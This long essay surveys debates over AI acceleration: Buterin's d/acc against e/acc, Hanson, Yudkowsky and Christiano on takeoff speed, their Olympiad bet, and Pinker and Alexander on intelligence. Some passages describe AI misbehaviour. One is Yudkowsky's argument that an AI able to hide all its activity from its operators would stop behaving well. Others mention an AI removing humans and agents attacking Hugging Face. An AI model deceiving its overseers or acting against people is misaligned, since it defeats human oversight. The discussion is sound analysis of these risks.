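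In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He adds that people have often given up dangerous technologies that were making somebody rich, including asbestos, leaded fuel and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. If he is right, people can at least sometimes choose the direction of technological progress.

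Buterin, who also uses the ozone layer as an example, agrees that one generation of technology often fixes the problems of the last but denies that this happens by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about climate change drew in engineers and public money. He says that trying to "maximize profit" would not have led in these directions automatically.

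Accelerationists have a decent answer, which is that past attempts to steer technology have sometimes gone badly. Andreessen considers the West's retreat from nuclear power one of the worst mistakes of his lifetime, and blames it on the principle that a technology must be proved safe before anyone may use it. He returned to nuclear power in a 2025 podcast conversation, Andreessen and Ellis's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, which presents the nuclear debates as parallel to the worries about AI. He also shares Verdon's view that planners know too little to do better than a market.

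Andreessen's point about reactors is easy to accept, but governments also restricted nuclear weapons, and very few people wish they had left bomb-making to the market. The nuclear case therefore suggests that what governments choose to restrict matters a great deal, which is close to Buterin's view.

### Why Buterin treats AI as different

Buterin showed his essay to people on both sides before he published it. He thanks Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sriram Krishnan for feedback. Krishnan was then an investor at Andreessen's firm and later became an AI adviser in Trump's White House.

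Buterin begins by defending technology. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, which shows dips during both world wars but much larger gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. He thinks delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm, and that American drug regulators are far too slow.

Buterin then makes an exception for AI. He puts it in a small class with the origin of life and humans overtaking the other primates, because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. People who dismiss worries about AI usually compare it to the printing press, the telephone and contraception, which all had frightened opponents and mostly turned out well. Buterin takes seriously the LessWrong argument that an AI that could overtake humans would have reason to get them out of its way. He calls this speculative and warns against stories with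 many steps, but he notes that the argument has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance of AI killing everyone.

Buterin also wants more than survival for humanity. He asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they'd like to live in, and most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines run everything. He thinks the humans in those books are pets. He doubts that people could stay in charge of much cleverer machines, and compares the people to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave. The adult would probably talk the child into signing a release. Nielsen finds this plausible but too quick, since chess computers have been far better than people for years and have shown no sign of taking over the world championship. But chess computers, unlike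 the adult in Buterin's comparison, don't try to persuade anyone.

Buterin also fears what people could do with AI. Large tyrannies have always relied on huge numbers of officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse an order. When he wrote, OpenAI had 500 employees serving more than 100 million customers. He worries that similar tools would let a 500-person elite watch and control a whole country, with an army of robots that would never refuse to fire. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or on any AI disobeying its owner.

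### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He asks whether a technology makes it easier for people to attack others or to protect themselves, and he would speed up the protective kind. Effective altruists already had a similar idea, differential technology development, but Buterin adds a strong preference for defences that don't need a powerful authority to run them. He thinks Switzerland's mountains helped it to survive with a weak central government, and he would like inventions that give similar protection.

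| Threat | Examples of what d/acc would speed up |
|---|---|
| War and disaster | Satellite internet; tools for living without long supply chains |
| Disease | Air filtering, cheap tests, early detection, vaccines people can give themselves |
| Hacking | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Fraud and falsehood | Cryptocurrency wallets that warn of scams; Community Notes, the Twitter feature that shows corrections approved by users with opposing politics |

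Buterin's best example is disease. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines stopping a pandemic with air filtering and testing, which together bring the number of people each patient infects below one. To illustrate why that threshold matters with made-up numbers, suppose 1,000 people have a new airborne virus and each infects three others. Ignoring immunity, the tenth round of infection would bring 59 million new cases. If better ventilation and filters halved transmission, each patient would infect 1.5 people, and the tenth round would bring about 58,000. If cheap home tests then kept enough people indoors to cut transmission by a further 40%, each patient would infect 0.9 people. The tenth round would bring about 350 cases, and the outbreak would die out.

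Air filters and tests only have to slow the virus until better protection is available. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin wants open-source vaccines, taken as a nose spray and manufactured locally, to be ready within a month of a pandemic starting. These defences don't depend on knowing who released the virus, or whether anyone did, and an air filter is hard to use as a weapon. Good defences also reduce the need for lockdowns and mandates, so he thinks they protect freedom as well as health.

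The example also shows where the approach could fail. Somebody designing a virus would presumably aim for one about as contagious as measles, which might infect 15 people per patient. The same filters and tests would only bring that down to 4.5.

Most inventions are also harder to classify than air filters. Nielsen points out that countries with nuclear weapons usually call them defensive, and that a country could kill people in another by withholding a vaccine, though this doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin admits that some technologies are both offensive and defensive, but compares the word "defence" with "freedom", which is also useful despite its unclear boundaries. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* objects that accelerating defences carries its own risks, since a good missile shield, for example, might tempt its owner to strike first. It also objects that supporters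 of accelerating defences neglect the political institutions that keep allies together and deal with threats.

A harder problem for d/acc is that attack may be easier than defence. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that blowing up a region of space has always been easier than keeping it in order, and that a small lead in intelligence may give a very large lead in destructive power. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. He thinks the only sensible policy would be not to discover them. The historical successes Buterin cites also all came after the damage was done. London had smog for decades before anyone cleaned it up, but nobody could repair a disaster that killed everyone.

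Buterin acknowledges that his list of defences doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence. He dislikes the idea of one international body building it. In nine polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather see a single group get a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the wait every time, by at least two to one in seven polls. Nielsen replies that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency would naturally vote that way. Buterin hopes that people will gradually merge with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at every step and later through brain–computer interfaces. Nielsen is more pessimistic. He points out that most people can't modify even an open-source web browser, and he expects the makers of the interfaces to end up in control.

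Buterin had described d/acc as a selective subspecies of e/acc, but by 2025 he had added a way to pause AI development, which no other form of e/acc has. Bitcoinist quotes his plan for a "soft pause", which he would support if he became convinced that making companies liable for harm was not enough. The chips in the largest AI computers would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could withhold the signatures and cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

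### Buterin against Verdon

On 25 March 2026 Buterin and Verdon debated for 98 minutes on a podcast owned by Andreessen's firm. The hosts were Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, and Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto, who has also recorded an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describes e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as acceleration with enough care to keep control. The running order gives about 18 minutes to open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and 8 to whether anyone should slow AI down.

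The two men's other essays and interviews suggest why open source would take up more of the time. Both fear concentrated power, which is why Verdon favours open models. Buterin has suggested that governments might ban extremely advanced AI research and require developers to open up whatever remains legal. Balvi, a fund he supports, requires the medical projects it pays for to be open source. Neither man has a full answer to the problem that attackers can also use an open model, and its developer can't take it back.

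They are further apart on delay. Verdon opposes it, while Buterin finds slowing technology painful but would do it in an emergency. Buterin concedes that delay usually does great harm. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos – Connor Leahy debate* reports that Verdon, in an earlier debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, accepted that there may be technologies people should ban, and describes getting to that answer as hard work. Having accepted this, Verdon can't object to steering technology in principle, so he has to argue that advanced AI isn't one of the exceptions.

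They also differ over whether Verdon's balance of power among many owners of AI would last. Buterin has tried to maintain something similar in Ethereum, where a fault in one program could endanger the network if too many computers ran it. The share running the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He expects superintelligent AI to be much less stable, since the strongest system could improve itself and pull far ahead before anyone had time to respond. Nielsen agrees, because information businesses so often end with one winner. A gradual takeoff would make Verdon's balance look much safer, but how sudden takeoff would be doesn't depend on either man's politics.

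### Accelerationists in politics

Both camps praised Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, and it inspired a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. Andreessen's side has influenced governments much more. Andreessen moved his support to Trump during the 2024 campaign, partly, the New York Times reported, because of President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He has since refused Amodei's request for a slowdown.

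Andreessen's firm was also among the first backers of Leading the Future, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The group is a super PAC, so it can spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its leaders say they want one national AI law instead of differing state laws, while its critics think they want as little regulation as possible.

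Only part of this is due to e/acc. The "tech right" in Washington wants America to win, whereas Jezos and bayeslord want civilisation to capture more energy and don't much mind which country does it. Buterin noticed the difference in 2023. He wrote that enthusiasm for American weapons makes sense only if America will reliably be on the right side, and he asked whether an effective accelerationist had to believe that. For now both groups oppose a slowdown, so they can lobby together. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether to sell China the best chips, because nationalists have an obvious reason to refuse and e/acc's thermodynamic argument doesn't provide one.

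Verdon thinks his movement helped prevent over-regulation, and it may have made opposition to AI rules more fashionable among engineers. But investors who own AI companies and politicians worried about China had plenty of reason to oppose regulation before anyone wrote a manifesto. Brockman's reported withdrawal from a second donation is also hard to interpret. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or decided that the first donation had brought his company enough bad publicity.

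## Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano on how sudden takeoff would be

Verdon hopes for a balance of power among many owners of AI, which would collapse if one project could go from roughly human-level AI to dominance in days or months. Yudkowsky thinks one could, and Hanson debated this with him on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, took up the gradualist side (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). All three expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about how much warning people would get and whether the leader's rivals would be close behind or too far back to compete.

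### Yudkowsky's argument for a jump

Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees. Their ancestors and ours split six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimp's. Yet humans have reached the Moon and chimps have made no progress toward it, even though our ancestors were never selected for building rockets. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this again in a long online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky argued that brains adapted to chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change in the design of a mind can bring a huge range of abilities at once. If AI researchers stumbled on such a change, the last AI built before it might look unimpressive.

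An AI could also work on its own code, and Yudkowsky compares what might follow to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first pile of uranium and graphite that could keep such a reaction going. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits each split causes, so one split leads to an average of kⁿ splits in the nth generation after it.

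Suppose 1,000 atoms split at once in each of two piles that look almost identical from outside. If k is 0.999 in the first pile, the reaction there has almost certainly died out after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001 in the second, about 22 million atoms split in the 10,000th generation.

For an AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose the first round of research makes the AI 10% better. If k is 0.8, the next rounds add 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, and progress levels off with the AI about 63% better than when it started. If k is 1.2, the gains keep growing, and the tenth round adds more than 50%.

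Yudkowsky developed this idea of returns on reinvested cognition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he looked to evolution for a lower bound on the returns. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so each enlargement had to bring in enough extra food or offspring to make up for the energy it used. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so extra intelligence must have kept providing enough benefit. He sees no reason why it should stop doing so just above the human level.

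Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes a premise from a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky that once self-improvement passes the critical point, it reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". Luuk objects that an AI trying to invent new physical technology would have to run experiments, and that greater intelligence doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. He admits that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work.

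Fermi's pile fits this objection well. A small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor emerge seconds late, so the pile took minutes to double its output, and people had time to push the control rods back in. Slow experiments and long training runs might slow AI research in the same way. The analogy also assumes that k stays constant. In research the easy discoveries usually come first, so k could start above one and then fall below it. The analogy can't show whether that would happen, but economists' growth models of automated research try to estimate it.

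### Hanson's argument for a shared boom

Hanson doubted that any one insight could matter so much. He thinks of a capable mind as a huge stock of separate facts, tricks and habits, each useful for only a few jobs. He admired the Cyc project, whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984, for taking this view seriously. If he is right, a brilliant new design improves only some of the stock. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* makes a similar point about complicated systems with the example of a world economy that has 100 equally important components. If one grew tenfold overnight, the total would rise by only 9%.

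Hanson also doubted that inventors could keep a breakthrough to themselves. Employees change jobs, rivals copy products, and a company with a better tool usually earns more by selling it than by hiding it. To show how strange the alternative was, he imagined a company called UberTool, which planned to build a set of tools that improved one another and then use them to take over the world economy. He thought sensible investors would laugh at the plan. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory tried something like this in the 1960s, when it built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones, and it invented the mouse in the process. The laboratory never came to dominate the economy, and other companies made most of the money from its inventions.

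Hanson sees history as a few great jumps in the rate of growth, from foraging to farming to industry, and he thinks that after the next one the economy could double every few weeks or months. But he expected that jump to spread between countries, as the industrial one did. Britain industrialized first and became very powerful, yet it kept trading with other countries, which copied its machines and caught up. Hanson thought the next jump would come from emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. That part of his forecast has held up poorly, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

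By 2021 Yudkowsky thought that events had refuted Hanson. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate, write simple code and imitate poets, although nobody had programmed these skills separately. This counts against Hanson's view that abilities would arrive piece by piece. But GPT-3 got its range by training on an enormous quantity of human writing, so content mattered a great deal. The key innovation also spread between companies. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

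### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano kept Hanson's view that takeoff would be gradual but dropped most of his other views. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows about 3%. Here are yearly growth rates for two imaginary worlds, one where takeoff is slow by this definition and one where it isn't.

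| Year | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 25% | 4% |
| 6 | 35% | 5% |
| 7 | 60% | 8% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

In the slow world, output more than doubles between the start of year 3 and the end of year 6, so people see years of very strange economic news before the first one-year doubling. In the fast world, output grows by only 23% in the four years before the explosion, so a government watching GDP for a warning would have missed it.

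Even in a "slow" takeoff, the economy goes from near-normal growth to doubling every year in less than a decade. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's argument, notes that his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano says that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems would already be changing everything. Yudkowsky thought this was a disingenuous way to put it, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later.

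Economic history gives Christiano some support. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, beginning in the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Growth sped up enormously, but mostly in stages. It stopped speeding up in about 1975, and the doublings since have taken 20 years or more. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo searched the record for a fast doubling with no slower one before it, which would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. He found perhaps one, at the beginning of agriculture around 9000 BC, where the records are very sparse.

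The test is awkward, though, because it can count a takeoff as slow even when AI's output triples every year. A calculation in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that growth rate, and also that AI can do any human job and that people produce 1 unit of output a year. When AI goes from 1 unit to 3, total output goes from 2 to 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI reached 1 unit, it was producing 1/81 of a unit, so the total had grown from 1.01 to 2. With a little ordinary growth in what people produce, that becomes a full doubling over four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

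If AI's output instead quadruples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from half a unit to 2. Total output had grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, so this takeoff counts as fast. But people living through the two takeoffs would notice little difference in kind, and neither involves a basement project that surprises the world.

### Why a weaker system should come first

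Christiano expects a warning mainly because weaker AI would already be very profitable. If somebody could pay for an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have paid half as much for one able to transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. With so many investors looking for such profits, he doubts that anyone will leave a giant improvement for the next team to find.

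He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one AI could "foom" in a day, a worse one built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the worse one would have got there first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers roughly when it improves things as fast as they do. He thought AI might then take about a year to double its impact, and less time for each further doubling.

Christiano answers the comparison with chimps by saying that evolution wasn't trying to make them useful. The traits evolution selects for change smoothly, he argues, but other traits can jump. AI developers want usefulness, so if general intelligence is useful, they will build clumsy versions of it as early as they can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* partly supports him by finding that large technological jumps are rare, but it includes human evolution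 among the proposed reasons AGI might be an exception.

Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse system will come before a very powerful AI, but he denies that its effects will be only slightly smaller. Nobody can point to an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value, he says, and an hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was nearly critical and produced hardly any power. His most worrying example is an AI that can deceive its operators. If it can hide only 95% of its activity, it has good reason to behave, because they would catch it misbehaving. If it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, so a small gain in skill could completely change its behaviour.

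Yudkowsky also thinks laws and bureaucracy will keep AI's effects out of GDP. For example, a company that could design a vaccine in a day would still have to wait for permission to sell it. So in 2021 he mainly expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until everyone died.

Christiano has the stronger argument about investment. Sudden progress is much easier in a neglected field, and he pointed out that Go programs improved suddenly when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. AI is no longer neglected. But his argument about profits assumes that developers can control each system well enough to sell its work, which Yudkowsky doubts. Yudkowsky is also right that GDP is a poor warning sign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened Amodei into asking for a slowdown but had no noticeable effect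 on world output.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed strongly but had great trouble finding something to bet on, because their predictions diverge mainly at the end of the world, when winnings would be hard to collect. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming events had surprised the gradualists without saying beforehand what would happen.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a modest disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal under the usual time limits at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least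 16%" for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

The deadline was slightly unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, so an AI built that autumn would have counted. Christiano asked for the stricter version, in which the AI had to exist before the contest. His comment is preserved on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of the prediction market about the forecasts.

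Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" rather than money, and Christiano measured it in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that experimental models had solved five of the six problems inside the time limit. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Contest officials graded DeepMind's answers, and former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded its answers. Yudkowsky therefore won under both his own deadline and the stricter one. A commenter under the original post reports that Christiano confirmed this.

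Christiano's 4% forecast held up better. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest problem under his rule. A DeepMind system had solved problem 6 the year before, but it needed far more time than contestants get, and the hardest problem that year under his rule was problem 3, which the system couldn't solve.

Christiano had written in advance that an AI gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Those are big changes to base on a school maths contest. In the same post, he also explained that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to break.

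The second thought looks sounder now. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the models solved only easy and medium problems, which AI could already solve at times, so the gold reflected better reliability rather than a new capability. The problem they missed is one of only three Olympiad problems since 2000 rated "brutal". AI won gold sooner than Christiano expected, but it wasn't much of a leap, because DeepMind's 2024 system had already scored 28 points, one short of gold.

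One bit is also a small amount of evidence. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's general picture a 10% chance and Christiano's 90% would move to about 18% and 82%, and only if they thought the forecasts tested the two pictures fairly. Christiano admitted that neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

### Rivals, leads and speed-ups since 2021

The Olympiad result is better evidence on how long leads in AI last, because two competitors got the same score in the same week. Most leads have been short. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests and was free for anyone to download. R1 is a strong example of innovations leaking between developers, as Hanson argued they do.

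Outsiders can only compare the models they see, so a laboratory may be further ahead in private than it looks. Whether a lead is short also depends on the speed of takeoff, which is in dispute. A laboratory three months ahead would be about 19% better than its nearest rival if AI's abilities doubled every year, but eight times as good if they doubled every month. So the close race of recent years is reassuring only if progress doesn't speed up too much.

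Competition in a rich, crowded industry doesn't always erode a leader's advantage, either. In 2021 Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would lose its large markup as rivals caught up, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. In 2024 Nvidia briefly became the most valuable company in the world. But it did so by selling chips to nearly everyone, which is closer to the trade Hanson expects than to the conquest Yudkowsky expects.

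Christiano did better on programming. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up coding a great deal long before any takeover. Something like that happened, but he underestimated the pace. He suggested that revenue from OpenAI's Codex might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give less than $160 million after four doublings, in 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic said its rival product Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Yudkowsky had declined to predict much, saying he would have no right to be very surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap.

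The speed-ups of 2026 are more direct evidence about takeoff. In the 2021 chat, Christiano said he expected that, well before the end, AI would make people and machines together twice as good at advancing AI. He meant the whole field's actual output, after every bottleneck. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could measure this. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which comes close to Christiano's milestone, though only at one company. That speed-up came without an AI takeover, much as Christiano expected.

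That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Christiano thought the next doubling of research speed after the milestone might take six months and the one after that three. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains, and want laboratories to monitor it more closely. If the first doubling has just happened, the next year or two will test the two men's views much better than the Olympiad did.

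World output has not begun its four-year doubling. This is a problem for anyone who expects both superintelligence by about 2030 and a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because growth would have to average 19% a year starting about now. Christiano has moved towards Yudkowsky's view. He gave fast takeoff about a 30% chance when he proposed the test, and a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently his, puts it at 40–50%. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he offered to bet on fast growth before the end, but gave only a 25% chance of four straight years of growth above 10% by 2045.

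Yudkowsky's conclusion now depends less on how fast takeoff is. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban. Their main argument is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, which would be true whether it took a weekend or five years to build itself up. A gradual takeoff would help only if people used the extra time well. In *Takeoff speeds* Christiano imagined that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by then. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that Covid came in fairly predictable waves and governments still responded at their usual leisurely pace. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei called for a slowdown, which gives Christiano some support, but Trump refused, which gives Yudkowsky some.

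Christiano also thought in 2021 that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds, because the abilities that had built up in the meantime would come into use all at once. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is probably too short to cause much of a jump. The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants could lead to a large jump if the agreement broke down, so he would need to keep laboratories from accumulating better chips and models while they waited.

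## Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is a single scale

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how quickly AI would pass the human level, but they all assumed that such a level exists and that intelligence can go well beyond it. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from mice to people and then to godlike machines. If he is right, both e/acc and LessWrong have a problem, because e/acc's promise of ever smarter civilisations depends on that scale as much as LessWrong's fears do.

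Pinker's main opponent is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and thinks AI has a substantial chance of wiping out humanity.

### From an email thread to a duel

In June 2022 Alexander was arguing with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, about whether bigger versions of GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined in by email. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Aaronson and Pinker debated again in July. In New Savanna's response, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), the blogger sympathises with Pinker because he, too,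 likes to ask about the underlying mechanism.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, tired of hearing that people like him were paranoid, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker declined in Quillette. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers, and says bets should be about predictions people can check. He apologises for any offence but still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous".

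Alexander published his own open letter soon afterwards. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, although he had proposed one, and then answered Pinker's arguments. Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban. Robbins thinks their only real disagreement is over what kind of thing the machine is, and asks "Smarter at what?" in response to Alexander's phrase "smarter than humans."

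### Mechanisms and cruise ships

Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. He accuses doomers of treating intelligence as a sort of power that increases from animals to dull people, clever people, AI, and finally a machine that knows everything. He adds that no mechanism can know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

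Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect it to stop just short of the human level. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person, although cruise ships obviously are. They argue that size can't be a single quantity, because some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake is very long but only a few inches high.

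The joke works because a cruise ship is bigger than a person on every measure of size, so nobody has to decide which measure counts. Alexander thinks AI will end up like that. He grants that today's systems are "spiky", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but if they keep improving, even their weakest skills should eventually pass ours. This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, though it doesn't show that every skill will keep improving.

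Alexander's argument also doesn't require an all-knowing machine. A doctor in 1348 couldn't have identified the bacterium that caused the plague, however clever he was, because nobody had a microscope, but a much cleverer doctor might have suspected that fleas spread the disease.

Pinker's complaint fits some other people better. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warning in November of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It's hard to say what 1,000 times smarter would mean, or how anyone would check it.

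### What one factor can show

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on arithmetic and on mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists call the general factor behind these correlations g, and it typically accounts for about 40–50% of the differences between people on a set of mental tests. Alexander points out that Pinker himself has defended this finding. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania suggests that arguments about g led people to picture all minds, including machines, on one scale.

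Alexander thinks the picture is right. He says researchers have found a similar factor in rats, and he cites Reader, Hager and Laland on primates and MacLean and colleagues on a wider range of animals. He suspects that an animal's general ability may depend on little more than its number of neurons. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in language models' test scores.

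To find such a factor, a statistician gives each model a single number, f, and each test a weight, so that

score ≈ (baseline for the test) + (weight of the test) × f

predicts the whole table of scores as closely as possible. The variance explained is the share of the differences between models that this formula captures. Here are some invented scores out of 100.

| | Trivia | Translation | Maths | Grid puzzles |
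|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (f = 0) | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B (f = 1) | 50 | 55 | 30 | 0 |
| Model C (f = 2) | 70 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Model D (f = 3) | 90 | 85 | 70 | 0 |
| A person | 25 | 50 | 60 | 95 |

Among the four models, one factor explains 100% of the variance, more than in the real data. We can therefore use it to predict scores. If a new model of the same kind scored 60 on trivia, f would be 1.5, and we should expect it to score about 40 in maths.

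But the factor explains 100% of the variance even though no model can solve a single grid puzzle. Every model scores zero on the puzzles, so the puzzles add no variance to explain. A factor computed from the models' scores can't reveal an ability that they all lack.

The person doesn't fit on the scale, because they score below Model A on trivia but between Models C and D on maths. So "human level" is a different place on the scale for each test.

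The table also can't show what happens above Model D. The formula predicts that a model with f = 4 would score 110 on trivia, which is impossible. Somebody would have to write and run a harder test to find out whether the old factor still predicted the scores. The 80% figure has the same limits. Alexander describes it as the variance explained on "any benchmark", but it covers the whole table, so individual tests can fit much worse.

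A single factor can also reflect a common cause rather than a substance inside the machine. Rich countries tend to have better roads, schools and hospitals than poor ones, so a statistician could extract a single factor from their scores, even though roads and hospitals are different things. The common cause there is money, and in AI it may be computing power and training data. This matters less for Alexander than it might seem, because all the scores may keep rising together as long as companies keep buying more computing power and data.

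### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Alexander's other exhibit is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he describes as a sort of IQ for AI. Epoch AI's researchers give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and choose the numbers that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(C − D)])

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because some models have taken both easy and hard tests, the researchers can put all the models on the same scale. This avoids the problem with the trivia test, which can't measure improvement beyond a score of 100.

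Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best model at 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and at about 142 in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167, according to Epoch's page on that model. Epoch estimates that the best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, and a later estimate gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At 14 points a year, if the best model scored 50% on a test with a slope of 0.1 (an invented figure), its successors would score 80% the next year and 94% the year after.

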